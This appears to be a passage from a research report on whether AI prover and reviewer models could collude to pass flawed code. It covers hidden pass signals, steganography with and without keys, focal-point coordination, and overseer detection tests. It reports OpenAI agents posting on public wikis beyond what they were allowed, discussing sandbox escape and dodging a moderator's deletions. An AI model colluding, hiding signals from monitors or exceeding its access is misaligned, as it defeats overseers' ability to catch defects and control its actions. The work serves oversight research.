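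In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked out which similarities between teacher and student models matter for subliminal learning. They used small Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student came to favour the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

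| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a common origin is not necessary, although it makes a very large difference to the typical result. In one exception, a student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61.1 points.

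*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes the model towards a trait. For each of ten traits, the researchers tested whether adding such a vector helped a model predict text written under the trait's influence. The vectors helped most reliably when the same model had supplied the vector and written the text. On this account, the numbers carry a trace of how one particular model represents the trait, and other models pick it up less well.

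The trace may be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new numbers still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Overseers could in principle find a trace that lies in the frequencies by counting how often numbers appear, if they knew which numbers to count.

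Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the prompt. After training with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual prompt. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of only a small added set, called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the adapter can't fully explain it.

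It is also unclear whether every teacher's trace is unintended. Nief and colleagues prompted the teacher to put its love of the animal into its answers, so it may have left the trace deliberately. The teachers in Tang and colleagues' number experiments acquired the preference through training and received no such instruction, so those experiments are better evidence for unintended traces.

None of this shows that a reviewer can recognise a related model's parser by reading it. The students changed because researchers trained them on the data, whereas a reviewer's weights stay fixed while it reads. The experiments apply more directly to models that later train on the parser's source. Experiments with numbers may underestimate how readily that source would pass on traits, because its comments and names are mostly natural language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier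 work in which natural language carried traits to unrelated models more readily than numbers did.

### When both models miss the same flaw

Two reviewers are less useful than they seem if they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses a fraction p of all flaws, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

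p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws, the fraction that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 1 percent if the misses are independent, 6.4 percent at a correlation of 0.6, and 10 percent at a correlation of 1. At 0.6, the second reviewer catches only 36 percent of the flaws that the first misses, although it catches 90 percent of all flaws.

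The same arithmetic applies to the prover and the reviewer. An honest prover presumably fixes the flaws it notices, so the ones left in the parser are mostly those it missed. If each misses 10 percent of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the reviewer will miss 64 percent of the remaining flaws. Overseers who knew only that the reviewer catches 90 percent of flaws might suspect collusion after a few bad approvals, even though shared blind spots would be enough to explain them.

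Misses can also correlate because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Imagine that one flaw in ten is subtle, and that each of two reviewers misses 80 percent of the subtle flaws and about 2 percent of the rest. Each then misses about 10 percent overall. Even if they judge every flaw independently, both will miss the same flaw 6.4 percent of the time, which is the rate that a correlation of 0.6 gives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 suggests that difficulty varies in this way, since the model was much worse at finding outright mistranslations than at finding missing conditions.

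A second reviewer from another model family may help with flaws that the first family overlooks, but it won't help much with flaws that every current model finds difficult. To tell these two kinds of flaw apart, overseers can test related and unrelated pairs of reviewers on the same set of known flaws and compare how often both reviewers in a pair miss the same one. The set needs to be fairly large. With 100 flaws and a miss rate of 10 percent, two independent reviewers should both miss about one flaw, and two reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 should both miss about six. With 20 flaws, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1.3, and chance could easily hide the difference.

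Two checkers can also fail on the same proof by coincidence rather than because they are similar, as Lean's official kernel and nanoda did with the false Collatz proof.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the prover adds a comment saying that an unusual size check is safe because an earlier function has already limited the size. The comment is true and persuades the reviewer to approve. It is a signal by the definition used here, since the prover wrote it for a reader who would act on it. It isn't collusion, because it helps the reviewer do the overseers' job. The overseers can also read the claim and check it against the code.

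If a prover writes a false comment but believes it, a reviewer who approves the work because of that comment makes an honest mistake that the prover helped to cause. If the prover knows the comment is false, it is deceiving the reviewer. This is a serious problem but not collusion, because a fooled reviewer is not cooperating. A comment becomes part of collusion only if the reviewer approves for a reason other than believing it, such as the prover's odd choice of one word.

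A prover might also learn that it shares a blind spot with the reviewer and deliberately put a defect there. The artifact then contains no signal to the reviewer, who misses the defect innocently. To the reviewer, this looks exactly like an ordinary shared blind spot. To tell the two apart, overseers would need evidence about the prover, for example that its defects fall in the reviewer's weak areas more often than honest mistakes would explain.

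Training can blur the line between traces and signals. If a company trains its prover with a reward for each approval, and the reviewer happens to be lenient towards one way of writing lemmas, the prover will drift towards that style even if it has no expectations about the reviewer. At this point only the prover has adapted. If training also rewards the reviewer for approving parsers written in that style, the two habits can support each other, and on the view that Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe, this is signalling. It doesn't fit a definition that requires the prover to have expectations. For the overseers, though, it has the same practical consequence as a deliberate signal, since the feature is there because it wins approval.

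Sometimes someone other than the author deliberately marks a text. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks, apparently had her ministers' word processors encode their identity in the spaces between words. A minister who leaked a document unknowingly sent a signal of who had leaked it. If a vendor similarly marked its prover's output, the mark would be a signal from the vendor to anyone who could read it. A reviewer that learned to read the mark could treat it as evidence that the prover produced the output.

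### Rewriting the artifact as a test

Wartime censors sometimes reworded telegrams in case the exact words carried a hidden message. Anderson and Petitcolas describe one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The meaning had stayed the same, so the question suggested that the wording had mattered for some other reason.

Overseers can try the same thing with a flawed parser that the reviewer approved:

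1. They rename the helper functions, reword the comments, reorder the declarations and divide the proof differently.
2. They run the checker again, and confirm that the new version still crashes on the same hostile file.
3. They give both versions to fresh copies of the reviewer, many times each, and compare how often it approves.

If the reviewer approves the original parser far more often than the rewritten version, something in the original's wording or structure was helping it get approved, which points to a signal or a trace. If the reviewer approves both equally often, a shared blind spot is more likely, since the rewritten version still has the flaw and the reviewer still doesn't see it.

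The repetition in step 3 matters because a model's verdicts vary from one reading to the next. If a reviewer approves a parser 90 percent of the time, two readings of the same code will produce different verdicts in 18 percent of cases. A drop from 45 approvals in 50 readings of the original to 20 in 50 readings of the rewritten version would be much harder to attribute to chance.

Another comparison can help separate signals from traces. The overseers rewrite a range of the prover's parsers, good and bad, and ask the reviewer for a score instead of a yes or no. If the reviewer favours the prover's style, the scores should fall across the whole range. If the prover was sending pass signals, they should fall mainly for the parsers with serious defects. The overseers could also take flawed parsers by unrelated models and rewrite them in the style of the prover's sound ones. If approvals rise,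 style alone can explain the leniency.

The test can be wrong in both directions. An honest reviewer may change its verdict because the rewritten version makes the flaw easier to see, perhaps by moving the faulty line out of a long function. Giving both versions to unrelated reviewers would help. If they also find the flaw more often in the new version, the rewriting itself probably exposed it. Comments are particularly difficult because no program can check in general that two pieces of prose mean the same thing. If the overseers delete a persuasive comment, or reword it in a way that slightly changes its claim, an honest reviewer has good reason to judge differently.

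An unchanged verdict can also mislead, because rewriting the surface and structure would not remove a signal in the choice of algorithm or in an error message that the specification leaves open. The overseers could replace those too, but they might then remove the flaw they need for the test. If the rewriter is an AI model related to the reviewer, it may give the parser the same familiar style it was supposed to remove, and if it cooperates with the prover, it may keep the signal.

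The test also needs a known flaw, so it can help explain a bad approval but won't find those that nobody has noticed. It also does little against start signals, because a sound parser that contains one deserves approval both before and after rewriting.

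## Agreeing on a signal without a shared key

The secure methods that Hopper and colleagues describe work only if the sender and receiver share a key. The parser's prover and reviewer may have had no chance to agree on one, but each could still try to work out which signal the other would expect.

### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without a prior agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) imagines a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because her choice depends on where she expects him to go. Each has to find a place so obvious that both expect the other to choose it. Schelling called such a place a focal point, and many writers now call it a Schelling point.

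Schelling tried several puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or time arranged, nearly all chose noon and more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. They may have chosen the station because the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut.

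An option has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Similarly, if the parser has one strangely named helper function, two models can both choose it, but if three names are equally strange, models that each pick one at random will agree only a third of the time. What stands out also depends on who is looking. Schelling notes that only people versed in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

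In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran experiments on pure coordination games, in which players have no conflict of interest and only need to match. In the companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), they tested whether players rely on shared ideas of what stands out, with games whose solutions differed only in the labels on the options. The payoffs in these games give no reason to prefer one option, so if players match more often than chance, the labels must be helping them. Experiments have supported Schelling's account mostly in games like these, and less consistently when players want different outcomes.

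### Measuring coordination

Suppose n people answer the same question and m_j of them choose option j. The coordination index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the options. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. For Schelling's coin puzzle it is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75, while random answers would average 0.5.

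Chance matches are more common when there are fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index averages 1 for random answers and reaches 5 if everyone picks the same option out of five.

Neither version shows why people agreed. People who all like chocolate will agree on chocolate without trying to match each other. To find out whether people are coordinating, experimenters also need to know what people choose when they have no reason to match.

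### Language models in matching games

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues made this comparison for more than 20 models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). They reused 28 questions from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 for each city. In one question, the options are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with a partner who is also trying to match.

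The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. The main analysis covers seven large open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the families, the models agreed more than people did under "pick". Under the other two instructions, the models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions.

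Models from the same family agreed substantially more, because their answers vary less. The table shows the normalised index for people and for two model families, averaged over the questions.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
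| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform single model families on Nottingham's "guess" and "coordinate" questions. Their figures for Llama and Qwen don't support this, since people lead in only one of those four comparisons, by 0.04.

Asking people to "coordinate" rather than "pick" raised their scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raised Llama's scores by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. Most of the models' agreement was therefore already present when they were only asked to pick. Shared habits could help a prover and a related reviewer think of the same feature. But if the prover would have included that feature anyway, it is a trace, and the reviewer can't learn from it whether the parser has a defect.

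Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list. Since the order was random, two copies doing this would often choose different options. The parser's source has the same order for every reader, so choosing whatever comes first could work better there than it did in the experiment.

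The models failed most clearly where people relied on common knowledge of what others like. When trying to match each other's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. On a question about prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Between simply picking a prize and trying to coordinate, people's normalised index rose from 1.46 to 4.33, while the models' fell from 2.8 to 2.71. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

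A different prompt could remove much of the gap. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to think like someone from Nottingham, nearly all of them chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week. When the researchers recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. So models can find a focal point more reliably when told what kind of prominence to look for. A prover and reviewer with different instructions might look for different kinds of prominence.

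The study also included a game with some conflict of interest, in which two players divide discs on a board without communicating. If they disagree about who should get a disc, both lose a fifth of its value. The larger GPT-oss model, paired with human data for the other player, reached a joint score of about 61, compared with 51 for two people. Here too, more reasoning did not improve the result.

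Other evidence suggests that the ability to coordinate is widespread. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 and did not differ systematically between developers, although the models differed greatly in whether they cooperated when they could gain by defecting.

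All these games were open about the need to coordinate. In Aharon and colleagues' coordination questions, the prompt listed five options, told the model that it had a partner, and said that matching would earn points. The models didn't have to hide anything or use their choices to send a message about something else. The results show how well models can choose the same item from a short list, which is only part of what a pass signal requires.

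### Agents that met on a public wiki

In 2026, AI agents posted on the same website without any known instruction to do so. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, collusion.wiki). Most were on DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received only 20 other edits in the past decade. A day after the report, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards (*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, Reuters, 2026).

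The agents answered timed questions by looking up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. In one example, they had more than 15 minutes for the first question and 65 seconds for a later one. Knowing the later questions in advance gave an agent a large advantage, so the agents asked one another for answers and pooled their results. OpenAI had not meant them to be able to write to the internet.

The agents first tried to edit a different wiki, on 11 May. On 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on DSEwiki. Direct messages between agents increased sharply on 16 June, and about 13,000 edits followed within a week. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-chosen names, though the number of agents may differ.

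Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents came to choose DSEwiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have taught them to use it. If agents that used the wiki scored better, and training reinforced what they did, later agents could have started out knowing where to look. They would then have learned the convention in training and not needed to guess it. Von Arx and her co-authors don't know whether the task was part of training or testing, so they can't tell whether this happened.

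In *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the IT company noze interprets the wiki as a focal point that models with the same training converged on because they faced the same problem. While looking for rogue agents, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from another developer, to list old forums and wikis with certain technical features. The software behind DSEwiki came second among the wikis. This gives the interpretation some support, because it makes the type of site look fairly predictable, but it doesn't explain why so many agents used this particular one.

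The agents may also have followed precedent, which Schelling lists among the things that make an option stand out. They used several sites. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, and according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more. If agents tried many places and one accumulated useful links, others researching the same questions could have found it and added their own. This would fit the slow start and sudden growth, but nobody has shown that it happened. The agents' private reasoning might show whether it did, but only OpenAI has it.

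The case is good evidence that agents can converge without their developer planning it, and weaker evidence that they did so by reasoning about focal points. It is also very different from a hidden signal in a parser, because the agents wrote readable messages on public pages. Once they had found the wiki, they could coordinate in ordinary language. On 19 June, for example, one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ and posted a notice telling the others where it was.

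Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks this is where a "zz" prefix seen in later events came from. The researchers believe the wiki agents were a different group from those that attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face in July. If both are right, a label that one agent explained openly may have become a convention that others used without the explanation.

### Why signalling is harder than matching

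Players in a matching game know they are playing, see the same short list and win with any match. A reviewer reading the parser has none of these advantages. For a pass signal to work, the reviewer has to notice the feature, recognize it as deliberate and interpret it as intended. If each step succeeded half the time, given that the earlier ones had, one signal in eight would get through.

The signal is hard to notice because the parser contains thousands of names, comments and proof steps, and the reviewer has no list of five to consider. A feature that seems striking to the prover while writing may look ordinary to a reviewer reading the whole project.

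Even a striking feature may be accidental. An honest prover might use an odd helper name because it adapted the function from another library. To decide whether the name is deliberate, the reviewer needs to know roughly how often honest provers use names like it.

The reviewer must then work out what the feature means. A strange name could mean "approve this parser", "look closely at this function" or nothing at all. As with the lantern code Lewis described, the opposite meaning would work just as well if both sides expected it. Focal reasoning might help, since a word associated with approval is a more natural sign for "approve" than for "reject". But the more clearly a feature suggests its meaning, the more easily overseers can understand it too. For example, a comment that openly asked the reviewer to ignore the crash would need no convention, but any engineer could understand it.

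Failure also has worse consequences than in the experiments, where players who don't match only miss a prize. A reviewer that notices the strange name but doesn't understand it may mention it in its report, and the overseers will then look at it. Models that interact repeatedly could learn from such failures, but a prover and reviewer interacting for the first time would have to succeed without practice.

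### With a secret key, a public key or no key

A shared secret key removes most of these difficulties. It gives the reviewer a procedure for extracting a message from the artifact, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess which feature carries the message or what that feature means.

von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, showed that two parties can manage without a shared secret. The receiver creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. The sender turns the message into bits that look random and hides them in ordinary-looking communication. A warden who sees the public key still can't tell that a message is there.

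Hiding a signal without a shared secret key is impossible against a warden with unlimited computing power, who could work out the private key from the public one. The proofs by von Ahn and Hopper therefore make the standard assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. The conditions on sampling and the warden are much the same as for the secret-key methods.

| Method | What the models need beforehand | What the overseers can find out |
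|---|---|---|
| Secret key | A secret that both know | Nothing from the artifact alone, if the assumptions hold |
| Public key | The receiver's public key, with the private key known only to the receiver | Nothing from the artifact and public key, if the assumptions hold |
| No key | Similar habits and knowledge | Potentially anything the receiver can work out |

Using a public key would be awkward for the parser's reviewer, which would have to create a pair of keys, get one to the prover and keep the other secret. If every review begins with a fresh copy of the model, that copy has no information from earlier reviews except what is in its prompt or notes, which the overseers can read. Training might leave a secret in the model's weights, where it would be harder to find. The prover would also have to encrypt the signal accurately. If it needed a separate program to do so, its activity logs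 might show that it used one.

von Ahn and Hopper concede that public keys might raise suspicion where they aren't in general use. They answer that the sender is often the one with something to hide, and the sender doesn't have to publish a key. That is less reassuring for the prover here, because the overseers are watching the reviewer too.

The two models could also start with no keys and create a shared secret through a series of innocent-looking messages, using another method from von Ahn and Hopper. This method needs communication in both directions, and a reviewer that returns only "approve" or "reject" can send very little compared with one that discusses many drafts with the prover.

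### When overseers can run the same model

If the prover and reviewer share no key, the reviewer has to infer the prover's signal from what it already knows. Overseers who run the same model with the same information should be able to infer it too. They could ask many copies of the prover which feature they would use to request approval, and many copies of the reviewer which feature they would look for. They could then search the proofs and code for any feature that comes up often in both sets of answers.

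Researchers used a similar approach to find the agents' message boards. According to Mowshowitz, they asked OpenAI's model Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, then followed the patterns in its answers. The method helps only if someone thinks to use it. A moderator removed some of the agents' posts on 2 June, but the researchers told Reuters that they didn't uncover the activity until late August.

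Overseers can also test a suspected convention by planting the feature in flawed parsers from unrelated provers and seeing whether approvals rise. Von Ahn and Hopper consider a warden who similarly sends Bob messages and watches how he reacts. They have a method that withstands this, which is possible only if Bob can ignore messages that didn't come from Alice. A convention without a key gives the reviewer no such protection, because anyone who knows the feature can imitate it. The reviewer would have to judge from other clues whether the parser came from the prover.

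This defence can fail if the overseers don't have access to the same model, for instance because an outside company supplies the prover and changes it without notice. They also need the same prompt. The preference that Nief and colleagues' student model acquired nearly vanished under a different prompt, and a convention could likewise disappear when overseers ask about it in a different setting.

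The prover and reviewer may also share information that the overseers have lost or never saw. If both models worked on an earlier version of the parser, a bug from that project might stand out to them but mean nothing to anyone else. This shared history would work much like a key. With complete logs, the overseers could reproduce the same conditions, but they would still have to guess which part of the history mattered.

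A model willing to collude may also lie when overseers ask about its conventions. Overseers can instead test its behaviour by planting a suspected signal in a flawed parser and checking whether the reviewer approves the parser. But a reviewer that recognises the test can reject the parser and still approve flawed code in a real review.

Finally, the models may suggest too many features to investigate. Suppose they name 1,000 possible signals, and each appears by chance in 1 percent of honest parsers. An honest parser would then contain ten of them on average. The reviewer faces the same problem unless it can tell better than the overseers which signal the prover chose.

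### How rare the signal should be

The prover could signal with a very rare feature, so that the reviewer is less likely to mistake an accidental occurrence for a deliberate one. But a rare feature is also more conspicuous to overseers who count how often it appears.

Let s be the fraction of artifacts that the prover intends as signals, and let f be the fraction of honest artifacts that contain the same mark by chance. If the prover always includes the mark when it means to signal, the probability that a marked artifact is a true signal is

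s / (s + (1 − s)f).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 parsers are meant as signals, and all 100 contain the mark. If the mark also appears in 1 percent of honest parsers, 999 of the other 99,900 will contain it by chance, so only about 9 percent of the 1,099 marked parsers will be signals. If it appears in only 1 in 100,000 honest parsers, about one will contain it by chance, and 99 percent of the marked parsers will be signals. But overseers would expect the mark to appear about once in 100,000 parsers, and it would appear about 101 times.

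| How often honest work contains the mark | Chance that a marked parser is a signal | Total frequency compared with honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 11 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 101 times |

The last two columns are closely linked. When signals are rare, the mark's total frequency divided by its frequency in honest work is roughly 1 plus the odds that a marked parser is a signal. If 99 percent of marked parsers are signals, the odds are 99 to 1, so the mark appears about 100 times as often as in honest work. Whichever feature the prover chooses as the mark, as long as the accidental marks remain, it can make its signal more trustworthy only by making the mark more overrepresented.

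How reliable a signal must be depends on its purpose. A reviewer could act on a pass signal that is right only 9 percent of the time, because most of the other parsers that carry the mark may be sound and would have passed anyway. If a tenth of them had defects that the reviewer would normally report, it would wrongly approve about 100 honest but flawed parsers along with the 100 that the prover had deliberately marked. An equally unreliable start signal would be much less useful, because the models would begin the action by mistake about ten times for every time the prover intended it.

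The overseers' task is also harder than the table suggests, because they may not know which feature to count. Suppose they track a million independent features, each with an honest frequency of 1 in 100,000. Among 1,000 parsers, the prover would have sent about one signal, so its mark would probably appear only once or twice. About 50 of the other features would appear at least twice by chance. Among 10,000 parsers, the prover's mark would appear about ten times, and any other feature would be extremely unlikely to appear that often. Counting can therefore expose a prover that delivers many parsers, but it won't reveal a signal used only once.

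A prover could avoid the trade-off by using the mark only as a signal, and exactly as often as honest provers use it by chance, say in 1 parser in 1,000. But it would need to know that frequency and control its own habits precisely.

The reviewer would also need to know who wrote each parser. If the dishonest prover wrote only a tenth of 100,000 parsers, they would contain 10 true signals and 90 accidental uses of the mark by honest provers. A reviewer who couldn't tell the authors apart would therefore be right only 10 percent of the time when it treated the mark as a signal. A recognisable style could identify the dishonest prover's parsers, so removing traces of authorship would make even a well-hidden signal less reliable.

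## Why a reviewer would, or would not, go along with the prover

A reviewer that reads the prover's signal correctly can still report the defect. Its decision depends on what it stands to gain, what it risks, and whether it cares about the prover's aims.

### Which kinds of cooperation count as collusion

Dictionaries usually define collusion as a secret agreement. This definition fits a prover and reviewer that share a key, but it fits less well when a pair have each only guessed which signal the other expects, because they never agreed on anything. Economists face the same problem with markets, and they distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms talk to one another, from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without talking.

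Secrecy is also an unreliable sign of harm. A reviewer that tells the overseers about a defect without warning the prover is cooperating in secret, but it is doing its job. The agents that met on the German wiki wrote on public pages, but OpenAI had not meant them to write to the internet at all.

A broader definition counts any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion, including tacit cooperation and cooperation between models that were never rivals. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what is unwanted, often afterwards. Companies train agents to divide up large coding jobs and help one another, and the same behaviour becomes collusion if the job turns out to be unwanted.

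A third approach calls cooperation collusion if it comes at someone else's expense. But a reviewer that reports a defect defeats the prover's plan, so by this definition the reviewer and the overseers have colluded against the prover. The definition therefore has to specify whose interests count. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) does this by defining collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. Those rules can be hard to work out in a situation the designer never thought about.

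Defining collusion as cooperation against the overseers the models are meant to serve avoids some of these problems. Under this definition, models can collude without secrecy, explicit agreement or conscious intent. But to apply it, we have to decide what the overseers' interests are, which is easy for a parser that crashes and harder for one whose code is merely ugly.

### The argument in six premises

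A pass signal gets a bad parser shipped only if all of the following are true:

1. The prover wants to get something through that the overseers would refuse if they understood it.
2. The artifact passes the checker.
3. The checker leaves the prover a choice that the reviewer can see.
4. The prover and the reviewer give that choice the same meaning.
5. The reviewer prefers approving the artifact to reporting it.
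6. The overseers do not notice.

The second premise is easy to satisfy when the defect lies outside the specification, and the third holds for almost any program. The fourth is hard to satisfy without a shared key or a good focal point. The sixth depends largely on how often the prover signals and what the overseers compare. The first and fifth concern what the models are trying to achieve, which we can't determine through logic or cryptography.

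It would be a mistake to estimate the chances for the prover and the reviewer separately and multiply them, because the two models may be related. Suppose one model in a hundred has an aim that its overseers would reject. If the prover and reviewer are unrelated, the chance that both have such an aim might be as low as one in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model, the chance is close to one in a hundred, and they would probably have the same aim.

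### What the prover might want

The first premise can hold without a plot. Suppose the company rewards the prover for every parser that ships, and the prover finds the crash late in the job, when fixing it would mean redoing much of the proof. The prover now has an incentive to get the flawed parser approved, even though it gains nothing from the crash itself.

Motwani and colleagues describe this kind of incentive with a sum. An agent's objective J consists of a main goal g, such as getting the parser shipped, and a term h for the conditions attached to it, such as not hiding defects. Collusion serves the main goal better than normal behaviour does. Overseers punish collusion only if they catch it, so secret collusion scores as well on the conditions as normal behaviour. It follows that

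J(secret collusion) > J(normal behaviour).

The paper also concludes that normal behaviour beats open collusion, but this further assumes that the punishment is larger than the gain. The result for secret collusion depends on perfect secrecy. For example, if colluding gains the prover 10 and the penalty for being caught is 50, secret collusion is worse than behaving normally whenever the chance of discovery is above one in five. Motwani and colleagues stress that none of this requires an intent to deceive, since training towards a badly specified objective could lead to the same behaviour.

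A prover trying to get a flaw through review may not need the reviewer's help. If an honest reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws of a given kind, the prover has a 10 percent chance of success without sending a signal. If a signal got the reviewer to pass one in five of the flaws it caught, that chance would rise to 28 percent. But if the reviewer reported the signal, the report would draw attention to code that might otherwise have passed. So a signal to pass the code makes most sense for flaws that honest reviewers usually catch.

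The company can easily remove some of these motives. If it rewards the prover as much for disclosing the crash as for a clean approval, the prover in this example has no reason to hide it. That won't help against a prover with an aim of its own, such as leaving itself a way into the company's systems.

### Supervisors who take bribes

Economists have studied people in the reviewer's position for decades. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal can. In its running example, a production engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty, but can understate the number.

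If the principal can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer earns the same whatever the report says. The principal can then safely cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults. This arrangement fails once the worker can reward the engineer in secret. The worker earns more when the engineer reports few faults, so the two can share the gain, and the engineer reports few faults whatever is in the sample. In this example, no payment from the principal can make the engineer report honestly, so the principal would do better not to hire one.

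Tirole calls the example extreme. If the principal eventually sees some result that reflects the quality of the work, the engineer's pay can depend on that result. The parser's overseers are in this better position because they will learn of the fault if the parser crashes in use, though only after they have shipped it.

In Tirole's 1986 version of the theory, the supervisor has evidence that other people can verify. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, explains that the supervisor finds such evidence only some of the time. It can therefore hide what it found and claim to have found nothing, but it can't invent evidence. To prevent collusion, the principal must satisfy

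reward for reporting > stake of collusion / transaction cost.

The stake is what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence. The transaction cost measures how much of a bribe is lost before it reaches the supervisor. Suppose the agent would lose 100 if the supervisor reported, and must give up 2 for every 1 the supervisor receives. The largest bribe is then worth 50 to the supervisor, so any reward for reporting above 50 makes reporting more attractive.

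The principal therefore has three options: raise the reward, lower the stake or make bribes less efficient. For the parser, the company could reward the reviewer for each confirmed defect. It could lower the stake by running the parser where a crash does little damage, so that a prover trying to cause harm would gain less from getting the parser approved. It could also make signals harder to send and read.

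The first option is much safer when the reviewer's evidence can be verified. If the reviewer submits a small file that crashes the parser, the engineers can run it themselves, so they can reward such files generously without encouraging false alarms. They have no similar test for an opinion that the code will be hard to maintain, so rewarding negative opinions would mostly encourage complaints. Even rewards for crash files can go wrong if the reviewer gains more from each file than the prover loses, because the two could then profit by planting defects for the reviewer to find.

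### Can colluders trust each other?

Tirole's supervisor and agent know the same facts when they strike their deal. In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, Martimort and Laffont (1997) studied agents who can communicate and make side deals while each still has private information. Mutual suspicion might get in their way, and Laffont says that such obstacles offer some hope that collusion is less serious than people fear.

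The later results are mixed. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, note that in the 1997 setting, where the agents' private information is independent, the colluders faced the same limits as if they had known everything about each other. In their own model, a supervisor receives an imperfect clue about the agent's costs, and suspicion does help the principal. The supervisor wants to keep as much of the gain as possible, so it proposes deals that are less than ideal for the pair, and the principal can exploit this inefficiency.

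This advantage disappears if the supervisor knows the agent's costs exactly. The two then act as a single party, and the supervisor's information is useless to the principal. A supervisor with no information is useless too, so the best supervisor knows something about the agent but not everything. If that carries over to AI review, giving the reviewer the prover's full notes and working history would help it find more defects, but would also leave it less uncertain about the prover's goals, which would make collusion easier. The comparison is loose, since the economic result comes from bargaining over money, and two models may not bargain at all.

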